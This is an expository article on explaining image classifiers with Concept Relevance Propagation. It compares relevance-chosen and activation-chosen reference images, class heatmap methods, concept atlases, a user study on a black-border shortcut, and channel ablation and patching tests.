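Channel 350, in the second-to-last convolutional layer of an ordinary VGG-16, is polysemantic. The photographs that activate it most show brightly coloured cars and coarse-textured vegetables. Eight of the ten classes with the highest average activation are vehicles, including ambulances and fire engines, and the other two are bananas and artichokes. Ranked by relevance, the top three classes are "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile", and the photographs are mostly grey. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that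 the network uses the channel's response to coarse patterns mainly to recognise reptile scales. Artichokes have a similar structure, but their colours are stronger than those the network uses this channel to detect.

Achtibat and colleagues also checked how the channel ranked within its layer for individual photographs. For the alligator photograph at the top of the relevance set, the channel was the second most relevant, with 5.1% of the layer's relevance (ignoring signs). For the ambulance photograph that activates it most, it ranked 27th, with 0.8%. They describe this as no significant contribution, which is a little too strong, because the layer has 512 channels and 0.8% is four times an equal share of about 0.2%. But the comparison shows that the photograph with the highest activation can be a poor example of what the channel is for.

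The third case is easier to check because the channels are in the first layer of a ResNet-34 trained on bird species, where the filters' weights can be read as colours. Channels 38 and 55 both respond most strongly to green, but the photographs in which channel 55 is most relevant show yellow. Both filters favour green, but channel 38 also has negative weights for red, while channel 55 has negative weights for blue. Adding red light to a green patch turns it yellow, which suppresses channel 38 but barely affects channel 55. Channel 55 therefore responds to both green and yellow, and the network makes more use of the yellow, which neither set of photographs would have revealed alone.

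### Images for one class at a time

A general relevance set can be confusing because it mixes photographs from many classes. Achtibat and colleagues therefore rank the classes by how relevant the channel is to them on average and collect a separate set for each of the top few classes.

For channel 457 in VGG-16's last convolutional layer, the top classes are "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen". The sets show red berries, red stripes and the red skin on hens' heads, so the common feature is the colour. Someone who saw only the hens might name the channel after a part of the bird, which the other two sets rule out. For channel 209 in the same layer, the top classes are "thimble", "limpkin" (a speckled wading bird) and "chain mail", and the common feature is a regular pattern of dots.

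The same approach can show that a channel has several uses. In a small network trained to recognise clothing, one channel that responds to thin lines is relevant to trousers because of their narrow legs and to bags because of their handles.

*When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) describes how these sets can help an expert name the channels behind a class. The expert can start with the channels most relevant to the class and look only at photographs from it. This saves a lot of work in a layer with hundreds of channels, but a name chosen this way may not hold for other classes. The paper used the images only to check concepts it had already identified, so it doesn't measure how much labelling effort the sets save.

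### Is relevance the better criterion?

Achtibat and colleagues argue that photographs chosen by relevance are better because they are certain to have played an important part in a prediction. This argument is partly circular because LRP itself assigned the photographs their high relevance, so the certainty depends on how accurate LRP is.

Sorting by relevance also makes some of LRP's faults worse. The basic rule's inflated relevances might occur in only a few of 50,000 photographs, but sorting will put those few at the top. It can also miss a good example when LRP gives a channel too little relevance because the class score has levelled off.

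Their other main argument is that sets chosen by relevance change less than sets chosen by activation when the investigator switches between the sum and the maximum. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, for example, the images ranked highest by either relevance score suggest that channel 245 detects rows of piano or xylophone keys, while those ranked highest by maximum activation show dogs with bright fur. This stability makes the choice between sum and maximum matter less, but it doesn't show that the chosen set is correct. Some of the stability may come from the class score, which scales the relevance at every position and so pushes the same photographs up both rankings.

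The class score also biases the ranking towards confident predictions. Suppose a channel accounts for 10% of a class score of 30 in one photograph and 20% of a score of 12 in another. Its relevance is 3 in the first and 2.4 in the second, so the first ranks higher even though the channel accounts for a smaller share of its score. Achtibat and colleagues consider this bias an advantage within the original dataset, because it filters out photographs the network fails to recognise. The bias also favours photographs with plenty of other evidence for the class, and that evidence can distract a person trying to name the channel.

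A more basic limit is that relevance can only reveal uses of a channel that affect the network's output classes. If a channel responds strongly to handwriting but no class depends on handwriting, relevance maximisation may never show that response, even though it could matter if someone retrained the final layer for another task.

### Per-layer normalisation

The bias towards confident predictions becomes a problem when the investigator adds photographs from another dataset. A bird classifier will usually give low scores to photographs of furniture or flowers, so these rarely reach the top of the ranking, although they may be the clearest examples of a colour or texture. Achtibat and colleagues correct for this by dividing a channel's relevance by the total size of all the relevances in its layer:

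R_norm = R_c / Σ_k |R_k|

R_c is the chosen channel's relevance, and the sum adds the absolute relevance of every channel k in the layer. The result is always between −1 and 1. For the two photographs in the example, if all the relevances are positive and add up to the class score, the normalised values are 3/30 = 0.10 and 2.4/12 = 0.20, which reverses their order.

One experiment compared the bird classifier's reference sets with and without normalisation, after adding ImageNet photographs to the search. Normalisation brought more ImageNet photographs into the sets, leaving fewer of the original bird photographs, which show how the network normally uses each channel.

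Normalisation removes a bias, but it also lets a photograph rank highly when its score for the class is very low. For example, a bird classifier's score for "goldfinch" on a photograph of a yellow taxi may be close to zero, but a channel can still have a large share of the relevance behind that score. Achtibat and colleagues advise caution when choosing a class for photographs without true labels, and suggest using only the true class where there is one.

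Normalised values are also unsuitable for comparing channels in different layers. In a ResNet-34, Achtibat and colleagues found that one layer received about 52% of the total relevance on average and another about 0.6%, because most of the relevance passed through the skip connections. Normalisation hides this difference by scaling both layers to the same total. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) warn that even without normalisation, existing LRP methods don't guarantee that relevances from different layers are comparable. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, they propose a measure designed to provide that guarantee.

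### Evidence from newer work

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 support the general argument against relying on activation alone. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that the most activating examples show only correlations. It describes attribution methods as necessary for causal explanations but often hard to interpret.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) used Integrated Gradients instead of LRP to calculate how much ResNet-50 channels contributed to the highest class score for each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. Contributions were concentrated in fewer places than activations, and this held for other attribution methods too. The difference between activation and contribution is therefore not just a product of LRP's rules.

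Relevance can also help generate synthetic images. *VITAL* (2025) adjusts an image until its activations resemble those of real example patches, weighting each activation by its relevance to the unit under study. The weighting is meant to keep out background features that happen to be active in the examples. It reflects how much lower-layer activations contribute to the unit, not how much the unit contributes to a class, so the images show what activates the unit but not what the network uses it for.

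In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether taking a network's output into account helps. They trained an encoder to match a network's activations with CLIP embeddings of both the input image and the class the network predicted. For each ImageNet class, they selected the five units that best matched the class name and set their activations to zero. In a ResNet-50, accuracy fell by 17.2 percentage points, compared with 9.0 points for units selected by activation. In a vision transformer, the units selected by activation had the larger effect, 1.4 points compared with 0.04.

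Shi and colleagues' comparison of training signals bears more directly on the choice between relevance and activation. When they trained the encoder only on predicted classes, removing the selected ResNet-50 units caused a drop of 18.0 points, against 12.6 for an encoder trained only on input images. They then used a CLIP model to classify textures that were not among the training classes. Doubling the activations of the selected units should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell by 2.6 points with the output-only encoder and rose by 0.7 with the input-only encoder. Shi and colleagues recommend combining the two signals, although the input-only encoder did better than the combination on the textures. The results suggest that information about outputs helps with the classes a network already predicts and may be misleading for others. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric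 Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports a similar conclusion for language models. Descriptions based on outputs captured a feature's effects better than those based on activating inputs, and combining the two worked best overall.

Xiong and colleagues, some of whom work at the Berlin institutions that developed CRP, compared relevance with the effect of removing parts of a network. For combinations of VGG-16 channels in different layers, their new joint measure correlated at 0.53 with the measured effect. Adding up the channels' separate relevances gave a correlation of 0.0005, no better than adding up their activations. The test measured how channels interact, which separate relevances aren't designed to capture, so it provides little evidence about ranking images for one channel.

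None of these studies compares relevance-chosen and activation-chosen photographs for the same channels. Achtibat and colleagues' user study doesn't either, because it tested relevance-chosen images and channel heatmaps together against ordinary heatmaps. A fair comparison would need two tasks. Seeing the activation set should give people an advantage at predicting which new photograph activates the channel more, the task in Borowski and colleagues' experiments, while the relevance set should give them an advantage at predicting which photograph's class score the channel supported.

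### When to show both sets

Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both sets, since they give different views of a channel. *Localizing predictive concepts* similarly supplements its DNA heatmaps for one cell type with heatmaps that start from a unit's own activation.

The relevance set for "zebra" is the natural one to show beside the zebra prediction, because it shows how the network uses the suspected stripe channel for that class. But it may consist entirely of zebras, and then it can't distinguish "striped" from "zebra". The activation set might add deckchairs and striped shirts, which would support the name "striped". If it showed printed text instead, the investigator would need a name that covers both text and stripes, such as "sharp black and white edges", and could add that the network uses the channel for stripes when it recognises zebras. Anyone who publishes such images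 should state the criterion, the class and whether the relevances are normalised, because readers can't tell these from the photographs.

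## What channel heatmaps show that class heatmaps do not

A channel heatmap takes more work than a class heatmap because it means little until someone has collected reference images for the channel and named it. Whether that work is worthwhile depends on what class heatmaps leave out, which follows from how the common methods produce them.

### Four ways to make a class heatmap

The gradient map is the oldest of the four. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* calculates how fast the class score changes with each of a pixel's three colour values, ignores the signs, and colours the pixel by the largest of the three rates. The map can't separate evidence for the class from evidence against it.

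Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that fade from a baseline, usually black, to the photograph. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the value for pixel i as

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂x_i dt

where f is the class score, x is the photograph, b is the baseline and t runs from 0 to 1. The values for all the pixels add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. With a black baseline, every pure black pixel gets exactly zero, however much the network relies on it.

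SHAP hides parts of the photograph, usually patches of similar neighbouring pixels called superpixels, and measures how the score changes. The effect of revealing one part depends on which others are already visible, so Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, average that effect over every order in which the parts could appear. Suppose the score for "zebra" is 2 with everything hidden, 8 with only the flank visible, 5 with only the head visible and 10 with both. The flank adds 6 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 5.5. The head adds 3 or 2, so its value is 2.5. The two values add up to 8, which is the full rise from 2 to 10. With 100 parts, the number of possible orders has 158 digits, so programs try only a sample of them.

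Integrated Gradients and SHAP can disagree even though both account for the whole change in score. Suppose the score is the smaller of two values, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients gives the first value all the credit. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the values can be raised, and gives each value half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

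Grad-CAM is the only one of the four that builds its map from hidden channels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first give each channel in the last convolutional layer a weight:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij

Here y is the class score, A^k is channel k's grid of activations, and Z is the number of positions in the grid. The weight is the average rate at which the score rises with the channel's activations. The heatmap is then

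L = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k)

The program multiplies each channel's grid by its weight, adds the grids together, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the photograph.

Adding the channels' contributions together discards which channel contributed what. Suppose a "striped" channel contributes 6 at one position and a "mane" channel contributes 6 at another. The class heatmap has the same colour in both places. At a third position, "striped" contributes 6 and "grass" contributes −6, so the heatmap is blank there, as it would be if no channel had contributed anything.

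Each term α_k A^k in Grad-CAM's sum is already a coarse heatmap for channel k. In a ResNet's last convolutional layer, the term equals the channel's contribution to the class score at each position, and LRP's basic rule gives the same numbers. Someone using Grad-CAM could therefore get a separate heatmap for each channel by not summing the terms. These heatmaps would be blurry, and interpreting them would still require reference images.

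Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM easily located the cat in a photograph of a cat and a dog, but the map was too coarse to explain why the network had chosen "tiger cat". They multiplied this map by a much sharper one from Guided Backpropagation, and the result highlighted stripes, pointed ears and eyes. But Guided Backpropagation did badly in Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests, so the stripes may stand out only because they have sharp edges.

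### Several features in the same place

Bird species are a hard case for class heatmaps because many of the features that distinguish them are close together. Achtibat and colleagues found that LRP class heatmaps for photographs of different species almost always highlighted the head or upper body. For a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, the class heatmap was strongest on the head, particularly on the black eye and a red stripe. The heatmap couldn't show whether the colour or the shape of these features mattered, or how much the plumage contributed.

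They then examined the channels separately in one layer of the network, a ResNet-34 trained on bird species. A "red spot" channel and a "black eyes" channel were both relevant on the head. Two "dots" channels were relevant on the torso, and a channel for elongated dots and stripes was relevant on the wings. They point out that the "black eyes" concept also occurs in images of cats and dogs. When they added up each channel's relevance, the dotted texture had the highest total, though someone with only the class heatmap would probably have chosen the head as the most important feature.

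Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the names are their own interpretation of the reference images. This layer receives only about half of a ResNet-34's relevance on average, so its channels may leave out a good deal, and the ranking applies only to this layer's share of the evidence.

In another example, a network estimates people's ages, and the class heatmaps for three people all highlight the eyes. The channels suggest a different reason for each person. For a child, the network responded to large irises and round eyes. For an adult in the 25–32 group, it responded to more visible eye whites and more distinct eyebrows. For someone over 60, it responded to wrinkles around the eyes and on the eyelids, and to a large nose.

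### Why a small feature can look more important

A class heatmap can mislead even when features don't overlap, because people judge importance by the brightest colours. Colour represents the relevance of each pixel, not the total relevance of a feature. Suppose "fur" has a relevance of 4 spread evenly over 8,000 pixels, and "eye" has a relevance of 1 spread evenly over 200 pixels. Each fur pixel gets 0.0005 and each eye pixel gets 0.005, so the eye is ten times as intense even though fur contributed four times as much relevance.

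Achtibat and colleagues show this effect in a VGG-16's prediction of "dog". The fur channel, number 274 in the last convolutional layer, has more total relevance than the eye channel, but the dog's eye dominates the class heatmap. The snout channel adds to this, because some of its relevance also falls on the eye. The same effect probably explains why the flicker's head stood out more than its dotted torso.

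An investigator can solve part of this problem without separating any channels, by adding up the class heatmap over the dog's whole body and comparing that total with the total for the eye. This works less well on the face, where fur, eye and snout overlap.

Programs usually divide a heatmap's values by its largest value before colouring it. If they do this separately for each channel's heatmap, a channel with 1% of the relevance can look as strong as one with 10%. All the heatmaps need the same scale for a fair visual comparison, and printing each channel's total relevance beside its heatmap also helps.

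### The concept atlas

Five or ten separate heatmaps are hard to compare, so Achtibat and colleagues also combine them into one picture, which they call a concept atlas. The program divides the photograph into superpixels and adds up each channel's relevance within each one:

R_region(c) = Σ_i R_i(c)

where c is the channel and the sum covers the pixels in the region. It then fills the region with the colour assigned to the channel with the highest total, and draws dots in the colour of the runner-up. If "red spot" has 0.8 in a region, "black eyes" has 0.5 and "dots" has 0.1, the region gets the colour of "red spot" with dots for "black eyes".

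In the flicker's atlas, "red spot" and "black eyes" are the most relevant channels on the head, and the two "dots" channels cover most of the upper body. "Red spot" also ranks second in the tail, where the bird has a red streak that is easy to overlook. For a photograph of a green anole lizard, the atlas separates a channel for lizard legs and heads from channels for a stone wall, green vegetation and grainy texture. Another channel, for dark spots with bright borders, is relevant at the eye.

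The atlas can also show when none of the most relevant channels respond to the object named by the label. A VGG-16 correctly classified a photograph of a man standing in water as "swimming trunks". Of its five most relevant channels, three responded to the man's upper body, skin and hair, two responded to water, and none seemed to respond to the trunks. Achtibat and colleagues regard this as a sign that the prediction is unreliable, since a man in the sea might be wearing something else.

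An atlas shows which channel is most relevant in each region but not by how much. In one photograph of a tabby cat, a single channel ranks first or second almost everywhere, yet it has only 5.8% of the layer's relevance. Large blocks of colour can therefore make it seem that a few channels explain most of the prediction. The atlas also colours regions with hardly any relevance, unless the program leaves them blank. Achtibat and colleagues suggest leaving a region blank if its average relevance per pixel is below a tenth of the highest regional average. They use the average per pixel because otherwise a concept that matters overall but is spread over a large area would be more likely to be hidden. Treating every pixel as its own region shows smaller features but often produces a speckled picture.

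Some predictions remain hard to explain even with channel heatmaps and reference images. For a koala, four of the five most relevant channels were relevant on the face, but their reference images didn't make it clear what they were detecting there. The fifth seemed to represent a tapered shape with no obvious connection to koalas. Achtibat and colleagues list several possible causes, including redundant or polysemantic channels, reference images with too little variety, and heatmaps that don't clearly locate the pattern.

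### The black-border study

CRP's developers chose those examples, which don't show that other people would understand a network better with channel heatmaps. To test this, Achtibat and colleagues ran a user study in September 2022. They fine-tuned two copies of VGG-16. For one, they added a thick black border to the training photographs of 30 randomly chosen classes, so the network could use the border as a shortcut. For the other, they added the border to every training photograph, which made it useless for telling classes apart.

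All the test photographs had the border, and Achtibat and colleagues selected cases in which the answer was clear. When they cropped out the border, the first network's class score fell by at least 20%, and by 31.2% on average, while the second network's score changed by less than 2%.

They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assigned 25 to each of five explanation methods. Each person saw 14 explanations, seven from each network, and judged whether the border had influenced the prediction. Random guessing would give the right answer half the time. Participants also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The table shows the averages with their standard errors.

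| Method | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (%) | Clarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference images | 80.9 ± 3.4 | 76.1 ± 1.7 | 64.1 ± 1.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7 ± 3.4 | 70.5 ± 1.8 | 64.9 ± 1.9 |
| SHAP | 58.3 ± 2.7 | 74.2 ± 1.6 | 67.7 ± 1.8 |
| LRP | 56.6 ± 2.9 | 74.3 ± 1.3 | 71.8 ± 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7 ± 1.9 | 77.0 ± 1.6 | 70.7 ± 1.6 |

With CRP, people recognised the border's influence in 89.1% of the cases where it existed and correctly ruled it out in 72.6% of the cases where it didn't. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%, so people wrongly blamed the border in nearly half of the cases where it had no influence. With every method, people were better at detecting the influence than at ruling it out.

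Participants' impressions did not reliably reflect how well they did. The Integrated Gradients group was the most confident, although its accuracy was no better than guessing. CRP received the lowest rating for clarity, but the difference between its rating and Grad-CAM's is well within the margin of error. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that some participants found the amount of information overwhelming.

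The difference in accuracy is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of channel heatmaps. People in the CRP group saw heatmaps for the four most relevant channels, each with a masked copy of the photograph, masked reference images and a text label. The other groups saw only one heatmap. Achtibat and colleagues generated the labels with MILAN and edited them where they thought it necessary. A label that mentioned a frame or a dark edge could have revealed the answer without the heatmaps.

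CRP and LRP use the same backward pass, but accuracy in the study was 24 percentage points higher with CRP. That gain could come from separating the channels, from the reference images, from the labels or from the editing. Finding out which would have required groups that saw channel heatmaps without labels, or an LRP heatmap with the same reference images.

Participants also knew which artefact to look for. Someone investigating a real network has to suspect a particular artefact first, and the study doesn't show whether CRP helps with that. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this limit and the possible influence of participants' technical background.

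In another respect, the task should have favoured class heatmaps, because the border is at the edge of the picture and nothing else overlaps it. A good class heatmap could have shown by location alone whether the border mattered, but these weren't good enough. LRP and Grad-CAM tended to show more relevance at the border when it mattered, but sometimes showed a lot there when it didn't. The border was spread over many of SHAP's superpixels, so hiding a few of them may have had little effect. Integrated Gradients produced noisy maps, and a black border is a poor test of it anyway, since a black baseline would give those pixels no relevance.

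Group size is a smaller concern. Achtibat and colleagues chose 25 people per group so that the differences in accuracy would be statistically significant. If they chose that number after seeing some results, the reported significance is overstated. But the gap between CRP and Grad-CAM is about 3.6 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

A group that saw no heatmaps would have been a more useful addition. It could have seen each photograph with and without its border, along with the class score for both. This group might have done better than the CRP group, because cropping the border lowered one network's score by almost a third and barely affected the other's.

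### Other tests with people

A simple alternative of this kind did beat concept explanations in a study published a few months earlier. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. They also made the animals' colour and the shape of the blocks correlate with the class, so that a network could learn to use them. Because they could change one attribute at a time, they knew how much the network relied on each. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of predictions, compared with 7.1% for the colour and 3.9% for the shape of the blocks.

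In the main study, 240 people had to decide which attributes mattered to the network. One group saw only a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by the network's score. Another saw concepts that an algorithm had found in a hidden layer, each with example pictures and highlighted regions. A third saw pictures altered step by step to change the prediction. The group with the grid did better than the group with the concepts, and about as well as the group with the altered pictures. The task was not trivial, since participants in an earlier test with 50 people had struggled to find both biases with the grid.

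This is evidence against assuming that concepts help, but it doesn't contradict the border study directly. The concepts came from combinations of channels rather than single channels, and their correlations with the network's score were only 0.21 to 0.34. The explanations also described the network in general, whereas CRP shows what contributed to one prediction. However, the task was harder because colour and block shape occupy the same pixels. A class heatmap can't separate them, so channel heatmaps ought to be most useful here. Sixt and colleagues point out that earlier studies of bias mostly used a single, simple bias, such as a background or a watermark, and the black border is also of this kind.

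More recent work suggests that individual channel heatmaps may be unreliable. *LLEXICORP* asked people to judge explanations built from CRP's output, and only 61% of responses agreed that the highlighted areas were right. Agreement was lower for concepts that ranked below the first. When people accepted both the pattern and its location, 89% of responses rated the explanation useful. Poor localisation therefore seems to be a major obstacle, although people can rate an explanation useful without understanding the network.

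A bad heatmap may also be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* describes experiments in which people studied a classifier's decisions and then tried to predict new ones. Those shown maps that highlighted visually striking areas but were unrelated to the classifier predicted its decisions less accurately than those shown no explanation.

Many user studies measure something easier. In *ConEx*, 58 participants matched a highlighted concept to one of five sets of example images. This tests whether people can recognise a concept, but not whether they can tell how the network uses it. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asked 43 people which of four class heatmaps gave the clearest and most accurate explanation. In the border study, the explanations people rated clearest were among the least useful, so such preferences can't show which method is better.

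The study design in *FaCT* (2025) could help separate the effects of the parts of a channel explanation. Its 38 respondents rated sets of ten example images, some with the relevant pixels highlighted and some without, and nobody saw both versions of the same concept. Any difference in the ratings should then come from the highlighting. A study could also vary the number of concepts. The border study always showed four, while *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compared explanations with 8, 16 and 32.

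### When a class heatmap is enough

A class heatmap may be enough when the only question is where the evidence is. Achtibat and colleagues studied a photograph of a safe with a watermark across the middle. The class heatmap highlighted a horizontal band exactly where the watermark was, which was enough to raise suspicion that the network was using it. Examining the channels also showed that the network was responding to white strokes and lettering, but a person could have guessed that from the photograph.

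Class heatmaps can also locate objects. In ImageNet's 2013 localisation contest, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* used gradient maps to reach an error rate of 46.4% with a network trained only on class labels. The winner, whose training used more than class labels, had an error rate of 29.9%. Channel heatmaps would add little to tasks like this, which don't require knowing which features the network used.

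Gradient maps, Grad-CAM and CRP need access to the inside of the network, while SHAP needs only the scores for altered photographs. SHAP is therefore the only one of the four available to a person who can reach a classifier only through a website.

Making a class heatmap before looking at any channels is also worthwhile, because a short list of channels can leave out part of the evidence. For a photograph of a hedge maze, four of a VGG-16's five most relevant channels responded to stripes or parallel lines, which matched the paths, and the fifth responded to green grass. The class heatmap also highlighted trees at the top and vegetation in the lower corners, which these channels didn't explain. An investigator can select such a region and rank the channels by their relevance within it. Achtibat and colleagues did this for a photograph labelled "tabby cat" whose class heatmap showed a little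 relevance on some flowers. The leading channels in that region responded to flowerpots and pasture, and neither was among the leading channels for the whole photograph.

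## Testing whether the prediction depends on the channel

A channel's relevance depends on the attribution method, so it needs an independent check. To test whether the prediction depends on the channel, an investigator has to change the channel and see what happens to the score. The simplest way is ablation, which means setting the channel's activations to zero. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares ablation with lesion studies in neuroscience, where researchers infer what a brain region does from the behaviour that suffers when it is damaged.

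### Why relevance and ablation can disagree

In the zebra classifier from the earlier example, the "striped" channel has a relevance of 6, and zeroing it lowers the score by the same amount, from 8 to 2. Relevance and the drop in score match wherever the class score is a weighted sum of the channels, as it is for the last convolutional layer of a ResNet. Ablation there repeats the arithmetic of LRP's basic rule, so it isn't an independent check.

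The measures can differ when a nonlinear step comes between the channel and the score. Suppose the output is

h = ReLU(s + m − 3)

where s and m are the activations of a "striped" and a "mane" channel, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If s = 2 and m = 3, the output is 2. LRP's basic rule assigns a relevance of 2 to s, 3 to m and −3 to the bias.

| Removed | Sum before the ReLU | Output | Fall in output |
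|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | |
| s | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| m | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| s and m | −3 | 0 | 2 |

The relevance of "mane" is 1.5 times that of "striped", but ablating either channel lowers the output from 2 to 0, because the unit needs both to produce any output. Both results are correct, since relevance divides up the actual output, while ablation shows what the output would have been without the channel. The effects of ablation aren't shares of the output, because they add up to 4.

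Ablating one channel at a time can also miss an effect. Suppose the output is 3 − ReLU(3 − s − m), where s and m are the activations of two channels and both equal 3. The output stays at 3 if either channel is removed, but falls to zero if both are. LRP's basic rule also gives both channels zero relevance here, so agreement between the two methods would wrongly suggest that neither channel matters.

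Something similar happens in real networks. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) studied image classifiers that combine two types of processing block. Removing all the blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the summed damage from removing each block alone. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes self-repair in language models, where later parts of the network partly compensate for an ablated part. A small effect from ablating one stripe channel therefore doesn't show that the prediction doesn't depend on stripes, and it is worth also ablating all the channels with similar reference images at once.

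### What to put in the channel's place

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral replacement value. According to *Circuit Breaking* (2023), a zero can be so unusual that it acts as a strong signal. The score may then fall because the network is in a state that never occurred in training. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) warns that zeroing can make information look important even when replacing it with a more typical constant would have done little harm.

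This is less of a problem for a single channel in a VGG network. After the ReLU, the channel outputs zero wherever its pattern is absent, so the later layers received many zeros from it during training. The problem is greater when 400 of 512 channels are zero everywhere, because the later layers are unlikely to have been trained on such input.

Setting a filter's output to zero before BatchNorm can also switch the channel on. Suppose the BatchNorm layer has a stored mean of −5, a standard deviation of 2, a scale of 1 and an offset of 0. It turns a zero into (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, so the "removed" channel is active at every position. Setting the activations to zero after the ReLU avoids this.

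Researchers commonly use two alternatives to setting the channel's activations to zero. Mean ablation replaces the activations with their average over a set of reference photographs. Activation patching replaces them with the channel's activations from another run of the network, usually on a different photograph. When that photograph is chosen at random, researchers call this resample ablation, and they repeat it with many photographs and average the results.

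The ReLU example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose m is 0 in half of the reference photographs and 3 in the other half, while s stays at 2.

| Replacement for m | Output | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 |
| Mean, 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Random photograph, 0 or 3 | 0 or 2, average 1 | 1 |

 *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares the usual replacements with a constant that keeps the network's error as low as possible.

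The results of mean ablation and resampling also depend on the choice of reference photographs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that both methods delete only the information that varies across the reference data. Suppose the "striped" channel's activation is 2, and its average is 0.4 over all of ImageNet and 1.9 over photographs of zebras. If the channel's weight is 3, replacing the activation with the ImageNet average lowers the "zebra" score by 4.8, but replacing it with the zebra average lowers the score by only 0.3. The second drop is small because nearly all the zebra photographs contain stripes, but someone who used only those references might conclude that stripes hardly matter.

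*The Hydra Effect* describes resampling as probably the most principled choice, because every replacement is a set of activations that really occurred. But combining them with activations from another image can still be unnatural. If the stripe channel's activations come from a photograph of a teapot and all the others come from a photograph of a zebra, no single photograph would have produced that combination.

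Removing a channel may lower accuracy because the network loses that channel's information, or because any disturbance would do so. To test this, Kousar and Zia replaced each block's output with its average, then compared the damage with that from shuffling the same changes among the block's channels. The shuffled changes were the same size and entered at the same place, but no longer matched what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, the real and shuffled changes did almost equal damage, with an average difference in accuracy between −0.044 and 0.016 percentage points (a 90% interval). In DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, the real changes lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled ones. Removing a single block from the MambaVision model lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points on average, so there was little damage to explain.

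These experiments removed whole blocks, but the same control works for a channel. An investigator can zero several other channels in the layer that are about as active as the stripe channel. If the "zebra" score falls just as far each time, the drop from zeroing the stripe channel is little evidence that the prediction depends on stripes.

### Removing channels in order of relevance

Achtibat and colleagues used ablation to test their ranking of channels. They ranked the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 by relevance for each of 250 random ImageNet photographs. They then zeroed the channels one after another, starting with the most relevant, and measured the network's confidence as a share of its starting value. They repeated the test starting with the least relevant.

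| Percentage | Channels that carry this share of the relevance | Channels removed before confidence falls this far, most relevant first | Channels removed before confidence falls this far, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 58 | 14 | 508 |
| 90% | 74 | 16 | 509 |
| 95% | 100 | 20 | 510 |

The difference between the two orders is strong evidence that the ranking reflects what the network uses, because an arbitrary ranking would give similar results in both orders. Part of the difference comes from channels with negative relevance, because removing them first usually raises confidence.

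Achtibat and colleagues didn't compare relevance with activation or gradient times activation as a way to rank channels, so the experiment doesn't show that relevance ranks them better than these simpler measures. The most relevant channels also tend to be quite active, so removing them first disturbs the network more. The test used only predictions with a probability above 50%, so it provides less evidence about photographs that are difficult for the network to classify.

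Removing the 14 channels is enough to spoil the prediction, but this doesn't mean that they explain 85% of it, because spoiling a prediction is easier than producing it. In the ReLU example, removing either input reduces the output to zero, although neither could have produced it alone. Probabilities can also exaggerate the effect of ablation. Suppose "zebra" has a score of 18 and its only rival, "horse", has 14, which gives "zebra" a probability of 98%. If ablation lowers the "zebra" score by a third, to 12, and leaves "horse" unchanged, the probability of "zebra" falls by almost 90%, to 12%.

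Removing the most relevant channels lowered confidence more gradually in earlier layers of the VGG-16 than in later ones. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that this is because many classes share simple features such as edges, and because other channels can partly replace the removed ones. In one layer of a ResNet-34, average confidence stayed above 80% even when they zeroed every channel, because most of the evidence bypassed the layer through skip connections. The most relevant channel in such a layer may have almost no effect on the prediction.

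Zeroing a channel lowers the score by the same amount whether the investigator calls it "striped" or "black and white". Ablation can therefore show that the prediction depends on the channel, but not that the name is right. Checking the name still requires the tests on new and edited photographs described earlier.

Patching can connect the two kinds of test. Suppose an investigator paints out a zebra's stripes and the "zebra" score falls from 18 to 10. The investigator then runs the edited photograph again, but replaces the suspected channel's activations with those from the original photograph. If the score rises to 13, restoring this channel has recovered 3 of the 8 lost points, which is evidence that stripes affect the prediction through it. If the score stays at 10, the stripes probably affect the prediction through other parts of the network.

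### The watermark on the safe

In the photograph of a safe with a watermark, the heatmaps suggested that a VGG-16 with BatchNorm was using the watermark as evidence. To test how much this mattered, Achtibat and colleagues ranked the channels in one layer by their relevance in the region around the watermark, then zeroed the top 20 one after another. The channels supported the prediction, but removing them didn't overturn it, so the network evidently had other evidence for "safe".

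The same test gave a different result for the "swimming trunks" photograph. Zeroing channels selected from an area of the man's bare skin quickly reduced the network's confidence. The heatmaps had looked similarly suspicious in both cases, so ablation was needed to show that only this prediction depended heavily on the suspect channels.

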